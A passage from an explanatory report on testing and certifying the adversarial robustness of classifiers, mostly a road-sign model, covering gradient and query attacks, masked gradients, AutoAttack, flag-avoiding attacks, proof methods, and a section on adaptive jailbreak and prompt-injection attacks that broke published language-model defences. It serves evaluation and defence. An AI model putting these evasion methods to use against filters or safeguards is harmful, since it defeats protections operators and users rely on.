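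This does not yet help the sign classifier, because road signs carry no signature of their own appearance. Garg and colleagues leave open whether the approach can work for natural tasks such as image classification. They also prove that a clear gap between computationally limited and unlimited attackers implies that some problems are hard to solve even in typical cases. A supplier who claims such a gap therefore assumes computational hardness, which nobody has proved, and the security target should state that assumption.

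Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study attacks and defences when either the attacker or the defender has much more computing power. For example, if one side has a budget of a trillion operations, the other has well under a million (the square root of a trillion). They prove that every classification task learnable within roughly the smaller budget has either an attack that works against every defender with the smaller budget or a defence that works against every attacker with the smaller budget.

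Neither result depends on hiding the weights. The attacker prepares the inputs without seeing the model, and the defender publishes the model but keeps a secret for flagging suspicious inputs. But the guarantees are too weak to support a certificate. In one setting, the defence either limits the error rate on the attacker's inputs to 54% or flags those inputs at a rate only 0.1 percentage points different from normal.

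To claim at least 60% against customers with 1,000 queries, the supplier would need a theorem covering every strategy within that budget, including adaptive queries and attacks prepared on surrogate models. The laboratory would also have to check that the service enforces the query limit. None of these results is such a theorem for an ordinary image classifier, so the supplier can claim only the proved 41%.

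### What a figure must state

Readers can use a robustness figure only if they can tell which attacker and product it describes. The table shows, with illustrative entries, what the laboratory would have to report alongside its white-box result of 52%.

| Required field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Each pixel shifts by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels | The same number means something else under another measure of distance |
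| Knowledge | Architecture and weights | The upper bound carries over only to attackers who are at least as strong |
| Query budget | Unlimited queries to a private copy | A result after 1,000 queries does not cover an attacker with 10,000 |
| Knowledge of the defence | Full knowledge, with an attack designed for this defence | An attack that ignores the defence may fail for that reason alone |
| Data | 1,000 random photographs of clean signs, with all 1,000 in the denominator | Other photographs or another denominator would change the figure |
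| Model version | Version number and a digital fingerprint of the weights | Retraining can change the result |
| System boundary | The model alone, without the service's cropping, filter or query limit | The complete product may be stronger or weaker |

The report should also state whether the figure is an upper or lower bound, and give the accuracy without an attack, which was 90% here. Carlini and colleagues ask for this accuracy because a defence that resists attacks but misclassifies many ordinary pictures may be useless. For an attack test, the report should also give the methods and computing time, since a short or badly tuned attack can leave the upper bound far too high.

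A supplier that reuses a model's robustness figure for a larger product needs to check which processing steps the figure covers. Maloyan proves that a fixed processing step after a model cannot make its answers less stable. For example, if the camera unit merges several labels into "warning sign", any picture whose label was stable still has a stable label. This guarantee does not extend to steps before the model, because cropping or sharpening could turn a small change on the sensor into a larger one at the model's input. If the product includes such a step, the carmaker would need a new proof that covers it.

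## Robustness measured by attacking the model

In the example with 1,000 photographs, the white-box attack set an upper limit of 52% on the sign classifier's robust accuracy, and the black-box attack set one of 78%. A better attack might have lowered either figure. Researchers have repeatedly published high figures that fell sharply when the same model was attacked properly, so a laboratory needs to know how these attacks search and how they can fail.

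### Following the gradient

A white-box attacker starts with a loss function, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. With the weights, the attacker can calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each pixel gets slightly brighter. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD). When the perturbation set limits the shift of each pixel, the attacker repeats three operations, perhaps 1,000 times:

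1. Calculate the gradient at the current picture.
2. Shift every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any pixel that has gone past the limit back to it.

The three-feature sign classifier needed only one step because its gradient is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the picture changes. Suppose the score depends on the shifts *p* and *q* of two features, each limited to 0.1:

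score = 0.10 + 0.2*p* − 0.5*q* − 20*pq*

At the unaltered photograph, the gradient suggests lowering the first feature and raising the second. An attacker who does both by the full 0.1 gets a score of 0.23, which is further from a failure than before. Steps of 0.02 work better, because the attacker recalculates the direction each time:

| Step | *p* | *q* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
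| 1 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.058 |

After the first step, raising the first feature works better than lowering it, so the attack reverses direction and finds a failure at step 5. The attacker does this on a private copy, so the product's operator sees nothing until the finished picture arrives.

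### Working from the model's answers

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, divide black-box attacks into score-based, decision-based and transfer-based. Score-based and decision-based attacks query the product itself, while transfer-based attacks use a surrogate model, which a later section covers.

Some score-based attacks estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time and measuring how the score changes, as in the four queries that recovered the sign classifier's weights. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which contains 3,072 numbers, a single step would take 3,073 queries. Square Attack avoids this by altering random square patches and keeping any alteration that raises the loss.

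A decision-based attacker sees only the model's labels. The attacker can start from a picture that the model doesn't label as a stop sign and move it towards the stop sign photograph until the label flips. Halving the remaining interval ten times locates the flip to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images. The attacker then looks for directions in which the label flips closer to the photograph, until the change to the photograph is small enough.

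| Attack | Information needed | Typical number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Architecture and weights | None to the product; often 100 to 10,000 steps on a private copy |
| Square Attack | Scores | Up to 5,000 in a widely used test |
| Boundary Attack, as first published | Labels | More than 100,000 |
| Six later tests of decision-based attacks | Labels | 328 to 9,731 |

The last row comes from attacks on an ordinary image classifier in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023). Only the fastest attack, RayS, needed fewer than 1,000 queries, which the NIST taxonomy gives as typical of recent attacks. The query counts are medians, so many images needed more.

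### One model, several attackers

An experiment on malware detection seems to show that the attacker's access makes a large difference. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested a detector that turns each Windows program into an image and classifies that. Its operators retrain it every month to keep up with new malware. The white-box attack got every malicious program past the undefended detector, while the black-box attack got about 13% through.

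But the two attackers were allowed different changes. The white-box attacker used PGD to shift every pixel of the image by up to 2 or 8 of 255 brightness levels, and didn't have to show that the result still corresponded to a working program. The black-box attacker edited the program itself, had to keep it working and could enlarge the file by at most 5%. It saw only the detector's score and tried 40 candidate edits at each of six stages. The gap between 100% and 13% therefore reflects both the white-box attacker's knowledge of the weights and the black-box attacker's much narrower range of allowed changes.

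Li and colleagues also trained the detector to resist one attack or the other. The table shows averages over five months and three alarm thresholds for some of their nine models.

| Training | White-box attack succeeds (up to 8 levels) | Black-box attack succeeds | Malware detected without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 13% | 70% |
| Against white-box shifts of up to 2 levels | 76% | 14% | 67% |
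| Against white-box shifts of up to 8 levels | 12% | 10% | 58% |
| Against black-box edits | 100% | 5% | 70% |

Training against the black-box edits gave no protection against the white-box attack. Training against the white-box attack gave little or no protection against the black-box edits, since the differences in the black-box column for the two white-box defences are small compared with the variation between months. The model in the second row let through only 3% of attacks when the permitted shift was the 2 levels used in its training, but raising the shift to 8 levels removed most of that protection.

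The 13% success rate is weak evidence that the detector resists black-box attackers in general. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector, and Li and colleagues suggest that the image model happens to dampen small, local edits. Nobody tried edits designed for an image-based detector. The test also used only malware that all nine models detected without an attack, which left out the programs easiest to hide. In one case, only 54 files qualified.

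Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, kept the perturbation set fixed and got very different robustness figures from two attacks. They attacked a phishing detector made of many decision trees, which classified 98.1% of web addresses correctly without an attack. Averaged over a range of perturbation sizes, its accuracy was 98.0% under ZOO and 36.2% under Square Attack. Both are black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query the model but not look inside it. ZOO reduced accuracy less even though it used more queries, about 980 per address at each perturbation size compared with 150 for Square Attack.

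ZOO estimates gradients from tiny changes to the features. A decision tree's output stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold, so most of these changes had no effect and didn't show the attack which way to move the features. Running ZOO for ten times as many steps on the phishing data did not help. A laboratory that had run only ZOO would have reported that the model was almost perfectly robust.

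### Masked gradients

An attacker who has the weights can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the sign classifier's supplier rounds each of the three features to one decimal place before computing the score. A tiny change to a feature usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the input. The tester would record that the white-box attack failed.

The input 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 still fools the model because rounding doesn't change it. A black-box attacker who raises one feature at a time by 0.1 sees the same four scores as before and recovers the weights. The rounding stopped only the better-informed attacker, and only because they used the wrong method. An attacker who noticed the rounding could run the model as it is but calculate the gradient as if the rounding were absent.

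In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some of these used steps such as rounding, some added randomness that made each gradient unreliable, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. To attack the randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

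The attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Without added protection from other methods, five of the seven had an accuracy of 5% or less under attack, one had 9% and one had 55%. The two defences without masked gradients kept 47% and 15%. Both relied on adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial inputs, and the one that kept 47% generated these inputs with PGD throughout training. These figures do not rank the nine defences, because they used different image collections and limits.

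Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs that a laboratory can check without understanding the defence:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- Random guessing finds failures that the gradient attack missed.
- The attack still fails on some pictures when it may change them without limit.
- A larger limit does not raise the success rate.

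If a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, this suggests the test is faulty, because a white-box attacker could also have used the black-box attack. The laboratory should find out why the white-box gradient attack failed and repair it. The repaired attack may well lower the measured robust accuracy far below the black-box figure.

The comparison is valid only if both tests use the same model and perturbation set. Even then, a normal-looking result can be misleading, because both attacks may be weak.

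The warning signs can also come from a badly chosen attack setting rather than from the model. In one of Rajhans and Khawarev's tests on a neural network, a single-step attack did more damage than PGD. They traced this to PGD's step size. Ten steps of 0.01 can shift a feature by at most 0.1, but the test allowed shifts of up to 0.3, so PGD never got near the edge of the perturbation set.

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tested it with adaptive attacks, which are designed with that defence in mind. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and broke them all with existing techniques. The original tests had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

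One of the thirteen defences deliberately masked its gradients. Its developers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for the version with adversarial training, but their attacks took only 20 to 40 steps, and they left out attacks that query the model directly. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, which smoothed out the jumps the defence had introduced, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Another defence was supposed to detect 71.4% of adversarial inputs, but it detected none after Tramèr and colleagues redesigned the attack.

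No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This complicates certification, because different laboratories should reach the same verdict. A laboratory that runs only a standard tool gets repeatable results but may miss an attack that would break the defence. The laboratory also needs an expert to study the particular defence, and the test report should describe what the expert tried.

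### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Standard tools still help catch careless tests. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and has no settings for the tester to adjust. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, halving it when progress stalls. A third white-box attack searches for the smallest input change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack with 5,000 queries, doesn't need gradients, so it can catch some of the models that mask their gradients.

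Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but one model, a version that uses slightly more compute gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The standard version lowered the reported accuracy by more than 10% for 13 models. Some of the original testers had followed published guidelines and still overestimated robustness.

AutoAttack remains the usual test of robustness in 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) shows how much measured accuracy depends on the choice of attack, even for a model with a genuine defence. One model it compares classifies 86% of pictures correctly without an attack. Its accuracy under attack ranges from 62% for the weakest attack to 49% for AutoAttack.

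RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench's main list for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 98 models published between 2018 and 2024. For all of them, the attack can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. For another 20 models, the limit is on the overall size of the change, and a separate list covers a collection with 100 classes.

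A supplier could cite a position on this leaderboard as evidence that a training method works, but it would be poor evidence about the sign classifier's robustness. Retraining the model on road signs produces different weights, and the leaderboard covers only faint changes to digital images, not stickers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training has held up under adaptive attacks but does not carry over to other threat models, which matches what happened to the malware detector.

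Evaluations reported under the name "AutoAttack" can differ in which attacks and test images they use. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits one of the four attacks because it posed no threat to the models under test, and uses only a quarter of the test images. The resulting accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than on the leaderboard. The difference is small, but a security target that sets a minimum accuracy under AutoAttack should state which attacks and images it means.

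Croce and Hein want AutoAttack to be the minimum test for a new defence. A laboratory could use it the same way, failing any model that falls short of the promised figure under AutoAttack and sending the others to an expert who designs attacks for each model's defence.

### Planting mislabelled pictures

A more recent idea is to plant weak spots in a model and check whether the usual robustness figure reflects them at all. Jung and Szyller changed the labels of a small share of the training pictures, which they call canaries, choosing ones that were probably close to the border between two classes. They trained the model with a standard defence and checked which canaries it had learned to label wrongly. They then tested whether a white-box attacker could restore the correct label without exceeding the usual limit on pixel changes.

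With 1% canaries and adversarial training, the ordinary attack succeeded on 37% of normal test pictures, and the canary attack succeeded on 91% of the canaries the model had learned. Half the permitted pixel change was enough for 61% of them. Three defences had similar attack success rates on normal pictures, between 35% and 39%, but their rates on the canaries were 91%, 89% and 64%.

The method audits the defended model and the way people summarise its robustness. It doesn't test whether the attack was strong enough, since Jung and Szyller used ordinary 20-step PGD in both cases. The high rates also need some caution, because a canary carries a wrong label that the model had to learn despite the evidence of similar pictures. Pushing it back to the correct label may be easier than making the model misread a real stop sign, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of some group of real road signs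 would fail.

A testing laboratory would find the method hard to use, because it requires retraining the model with altered data, and the retrained model is not the one in the product. A developer could run the audit before choosing a defence and give the laboratory the results as reasonable supporting evidence about the training method.

### Language models and adaptive attackers

Tests of language models followed a similar course several years later. Developers want these models to resist jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content, and prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) criticise most developers for testing their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with automated attacks that took no account of the defence.

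Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The team found these attacks using gradients, automated search, a second language model trained by trial and error, and a competition with more than 500 people.

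Two defences that add instructions or markers to the model's input let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed list but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four separate filters that look for suspicious text, three let through more than 90% of attacks, and the most resistant let through 71%. The filter results assume that the attacker can see the filter's confidence score, which many products would not reveal.

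Attacks on a defence called MELON isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge better than the malware study does. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute instruction and compares the model's actions in the two runs. An automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence, and the same kind of search succeeded in 95% with full information. Secrecy about the defence reduced the attacker's success somewhat, but a buyer would be unlikely to consider a product secure when about three-quarters of attacks still work.

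Human attackers remain important for these tests. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the competition's participants succeeded in all of them. The participants' result counts a scenario as broken if any one of hundreds of people broke it, so a single attacker would probably do worse.

A laboratory could not use these figures directly in an attack potential score, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, and they argue that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it within 24 hours. The Common Criteria would give such a defence only slightly more credit. An attack that takes an expert one day with specialised equipment, public information and unlimited access scores 6 + 4 = 10 points, so the defence could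 reach only levels 1 and 2.

Automated graders often decide whether a model's answer counts as a failure. These graders are also models that an attack can fool, so their decisions need checking. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

### One attempt or a hundred

These success rates count a case as broken if a whole search finds something that works. A success rate per attempt, like the biometric limits described earlier, is a different measure and can make a product look much safer. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

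1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

To keep the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts below 1%, the developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%.

Small tests cannot confirm such low rates. If the true rate were 3%, a laboratory would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no success in 100 independent attempts, and an attacker who made another 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 attempts without a success.

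The formula works only when the attempts are independent. A model without randomness gives the same answer to the same input every time, so trying an input 100 times is no more likely to succeed than trying it once. Language models usually have some randomness, so repeating an input can help the attacker.

The success rate over repeated attempts also depends on how much tasks differ in vulnerability. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 1% whether the attacker makes one attempt or 100 per task. If the attack instead succeeds 2% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, the average is still 1% for one attempt but rises to about 43% over 100. The average for one attempt cannot distinguish these cases from the one in the table.

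Multiplying probabilities assumes that attempts are independent, so it would badly underestimate an attacker who learns from each answer. Decision-based attacks on images almost never succeed with their first query, because each query only helps to choose the next. A defender can also react to earlier attempts, for example by suspending an account after a few suspicious inputs, which may make later attempts impossible.

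A laboratory should measure the attack's success rate at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for one attempt. The report could give the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and state whether the attacker could adapt between attempts. A buyer whose product locks users out after ten attempts could then use the 10-attempt figure.

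### What a query costs the attacker

A real black-box attacker may run out of accounts long before running out of computing time. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that many classifiers exist to catch forbidden material, such as malware or explicit pictures, and that each caught query can bring a penalty. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × penalty)

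where a flagged query is one that the classifier recognises as forbidden. In all six of their tests of existing decision-based attacks, at least half of the queries were flagged. RayS needed only 328 queries, but 244 of them raised a flag.

They also designed versions of these attacks that trigger fewer flags, and tried one on a commercial detector of explicit images. Ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The cautious version needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. Facebook's published rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. An attacker who abandoned each account at that point would use up 25 accounts with the ordinary attack and 12 with the cautious one. Both attacks changed the pictures noticeably, so this detector was harder to evade than the research models.

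Avoiding flagged queries can leave the attacker worse off. When the attacker had to keep the overall size of the change small, the cautious attacks needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) works through one such case, in which the attacker needs about 10 accounts for 100 flagged queries but about 400 for the million unflagged queries that go with them. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

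Bans and alerts can be a serious obstacle to an attacker, so a black-box figure that ignores them may overstate the danger to a well-run service. Whether they help depends on the product. The sign classifier's web service has no forbidden class, so a customer who uploads 300 slightly different stop signs and gets the answer "stop sign" each time has broken no rule. To detect such an attack, the operator would have to look for runs of similar pictures. Bans don't apply to a car camera in the owner's garage, because there is no account to suspend.

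The number of queries an attacker needs also falls quickly when somebody publishes a better attack. The earlier scoring example assumed 800 queries, which take 40 days at 20 a day. If RayS needed as few queries against the sign classifier as it did against the model in Debenedetti and colleagues' test, the attack would take 328 queries, or 17 days. Access of less than a month is worth 4 points for opportunity instead of 10, so the total would fall from 20 to 14 at most. The web service could no longer pass level 4, even though neither the model nor the rate limit had changed.

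## Robustness proved mathematically

Attack tests can miss failures even in small models. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small network classifying an image of a handwritten eight. A PGD attack of 200 steps with ten random restarts never changed the network's answer, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change to the image that made the network classify it as a two.

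A robustness proof covers every permitted change, so its result doesn't depend on how well someone searched for changes that cause errors. The 41% lower bound in the example with 1,000 photographs came from such a proof. Two common methods are interval bounds and randomised smoothing, of which only interval bounds require the model's weights.

### Pushing a box through the network

With interval bounds, the evaluator replaces each feature of the picture with a range, which gives a box containing every permitted input. The evaluator then calculates the range of each neuron's output, layer by layer, up to the final score. If the score's whole range is above zero, no permitted change can prevent the model from detecting the stop sign.

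Suppose the sign classifier has two features and two neurons, A and B:

A = feature 1 − feature 2, or 0 if this is negative

B = feature 1 + feature 2 − 0.5, or 0 if this is negative

score = A + B − 0.2

Each range has a midpoint and a half-width. The evaluator passes the midpoints through a neuron like ordinary inputs. To get the new half-width, the evaluator multiplies each feature's half-width by the absolute value of its weight and adds the results. If the features are 0.6 and 0.4 and each can shift by 0.1, the midpoint of A is 0.2 and its half-width is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so A lies between 0 and 0.4.

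| | Unaltered | Shifts up to 0.1 | Shifts up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Feature 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Neuron A | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Neuron B | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.3 |

For shifts up to 0.1, the score cannot fall below 0.1, so the proof succeeds. For shifts up to 0.2, the calculated range of scores extends below zero, so the evaluator cannot tell whether a failure exists. There is actually no failure, because the lowest score these shifts can produce is 0.1.

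The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest values of A and B, which cannot occur together. A is lowest when feature 2 is high, and B is lowest when feature 2 is low. In a deep network, the gap between the bound and the true value grows from layer to layer, so the method may prove nothing about an ordinary model even if the model is robust.

Gowal and colleagues reduced the slack by including the bounds in training. They began with no permitted shift, increased it gradually and penalised the network for poor worst-case scores. As the network adapted, the simple bounds became fairly tight. Computing them takes only about twice as long as classifying the picture. Researchers still train models this way, as in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026).

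Exact methods avoid the slack but can take far too long on large networks. For their final results, Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per picture and, if it failed, tried a faster, less precise method. If that also failed, they counted the picture as vulnerable to attack. This may understate the model's robustness, but the figure is still a valid lower bound.

### Taking a vote among noisy copies

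In randomised smoothing, the developer builds a new classifier around an ordinary model, called the base classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of each picture, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the base classifier on them, and returns the most frequent label. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against, so it tends to mask them.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the vote can withstand. Suppose the base classifier labels a noisy copy "stop sign" with a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is more than one half. Then no change shorter than the following radius can alter the winning label:

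radius = noise level × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the value below which 90% of the distribution lies. With a noise level of 0.5 and a probability of at least 0.9, the radius is therefore 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. The radius measures the Euclidean length of the change across all pixels, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

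| Probability of the winning label | Radius with noise of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| At least 0.6 | 0.13 |
| At least 0.75 | 0.34 |
| At least 0.9 | 0.64 |
| At least 0.99 | 1.16 |

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Altering the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the most damaging base classifier would have all its mistakes on the side that the cloud moves towards. Cohen and colleagues showed that even then, the probability of the original label only falls to

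Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − length of the change / noise level)

In the example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the probability from 90% to no less than 75%. At a length of 0.64 it could reach 50%, and beyond that another label might win. This radius is the largest provable from *p* alone, because for any longer change, some base classifier with the same *p* would fail.

Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the laboratory estimates it by sampling, which introduces an error that a proof by interval bounds does not have. If 930 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "stop sign", the laboratory can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.9. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong.

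### A black-box test that covers a white-box attacker

Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier. A laboratory can therefore send it noisy pictures, count the labels and calculate the radius without seeing its weights. The result still holds against an attacker who knows the weights, because it covers every change within the radius, however the attacker finds it.

The laboratory can thus produce valid evidence with much less access than the attacker has. To compute interval bounds, however, it needs the model's weights, even if the assumed attacker is a customer who only uploads pictures.

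| Method | What the laboratory needs | Attackers the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | The weights | Anyone who stays within the perturbation set |
| Randomised smoothing | Labels for noisy copies | Anyone who stays within the radius and cannot predict the noise |
| A query attack that fails | Labels or scores | Only those with no better attack |

Even with black-box access, the laboratory would have to submit 100,100 copies of each photograph to follow Cohen and colleagues' procedure, including 100 to identify the likely winning class. At the web service's limit of 20 queries a day, a single photograph would take almost 14 years, so the operator would have to lift the limit for the laboratory.

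If the copies also pass through the service's cropping and filtering, the proof covers those steps, because under the theorem everything after the noise counts as part of the base classifier. The carmaker therefore doesn't need a separate argument for any processing between the noise and the model.

### What the proofs take for granted

Each kind of proof covers only its own perturbation set. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If an attacker shifts all of them equally, a proof with a radius of 0.64 covers shifts of less than half of one brightness level out of 255. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the same radius covers shifts of almost three levels.

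A sticker changes the image by far more than this radius allows. If a change affects only 100 of the numbers, the radius allows each to change by about 16 levels. A white sticker on a red sign changes many more numbers, and by much larger amounts. The carmaker could therefore report the radius truthfully and still sell a camera that a passer-by can fool with a sticker.

The proof also applies only if the product takes the vote. A supplier that had the smoothed classifier tested but installed the base classifier to save time would have no proof for its product. With 100 copies per picture, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for each prediction on a model for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, although newer hardware would be faster.

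With a small vote, the classifier also declines to answer more often, because the result is more often too close. It declined for 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can make the vote close on purpose. For a car, ignoring a stop sign may be as dangerous as misreading it, so the security target should count a missing answer as a failure.

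**Randomness.** The attacker must not be able to predict or control the noise. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) describe a typical assumption that the attacker knows the architecture and weights, but the product draws new noise for every query after the attacker has chosen the picture. The product therefore has no permanent secret that could leak, such as the class patterns that Shi and colleagues used.

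*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) showed that an attacker who tampers with the random number generator can make smoothing's estimate of a model's robustness wrong by a factor of up to 81. NIST's standard randomness tests, with their default settings, did not detect the tampering. A laboratory that relies on smoothing should include the generator in the target of evaluation and use its own generator when it measures the radius.

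**Exact arithmetic.** The theorems treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed a case where smoothing gave a certified radius of 1.26 but an adversarial input existed at a distance of 0.8. They designed a corrected version that runs at about the same speed. On the image classifiers they tested, its radii were very similar to the usual method's, which suggests that the error is rarely this large in practice.

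Rounding also affects other kinds of proof. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found adversarial inputs inside the stated radius for up to 15% of the pictures they attacked on a small neural network. The rate was lower, but not zero, when they also corrected for rounding in measuring the size of the change. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data. They recommend calculating with ranges that are certain to contain the exact value.

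*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) indicates when this matters. On three normally trained models, Murray found no ordinary test picture whose proof failed at the usual radius. When an adversary could choose the weights, however, up to 7.9% of the proved pictures had a counterexample, in a model that had lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Murray's check accounts for rounding and takes milliseconds per picture. The risk seems small for a model from a trusted developer, but a laboratory cannot assume the same for every supplier. A later section returns to tampering.

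The hardware can matter too, because adding the same rounded numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order can vary between computers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that an attacker could exploit this to design a model that misbehaves only in certain deployment environments. A more precise calculation in the laboratory would not reveal the problem, because it would still describe the theoretical model. The laboratory therefore has to account for the camera unit's own chip and number format.

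### Does a proof make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that proving a model robust does not yet make it secure, because the proof shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If an attacker has altered a stop sign so that the model reads a speed limit, that wrong answer can also be proved stable. As an extreme case, they describe a classifier that gives every input the same label with a probability of 0.75. With noise of 0.5, every picture would get a certified radius of 0.34, even though the classifier cannot tell one sign from another.

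*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on robustness proofs, also distinguishes between stable and correct answers. The usual measure of proved accuracy counts a picture only if its label is both. A laboratory knows the correct labels of its test pictures, so the objection does not undermine the 41% figure. It does apply to a product that calculates a radius for each new picture and treats a large radius as a sign that nobody has altered the picture.

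A radius proved for a picture that may already have been altered can still be useful if the attacker has a known limit. This follows from Zargarbashi and colleagues' definition of a proof. Suppose the attacker can make changes of length 0.5 at most, and the camera proves a radius of 0.64 for the picture it receives. The original picture is at most 0.5 away, so it lies within the radius and would have got the same label. The model may have misread the sign, but the attacker did not cause the mistake.

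Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays the same if the attacker keeps to the limit, but whether real attackers do is still in dispute. An attacker who sends tiny changes to get past a human reviewer might keep to it, but a passer-by who uses stickers to attack the system has no reason to.

They also worry that the word "guarantee" will give buyers a false sense of security. They consider the replies that partial protection is better than none and that these methods are still meant for specialists. They answer that buyers who misunderstand the guarantee may neglect other defences, and that specialists also need to know its limits. This seems a strong argument against advertising a model as "certifiably robust" without further detail. It is weaker against using a proof in a security certificate, provided the security target states the perturbation set.

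Publishing the radii can also help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses the radii to find smaller adversarial changes. If a photograph's radius is 0.64, the attacker knows that smaller changes won't fool the model and starts with a larger one. Once the attacker finds a picture that fools the model, that picture's own radius shows how far the attacker can move it back towards the original and still fool the model.

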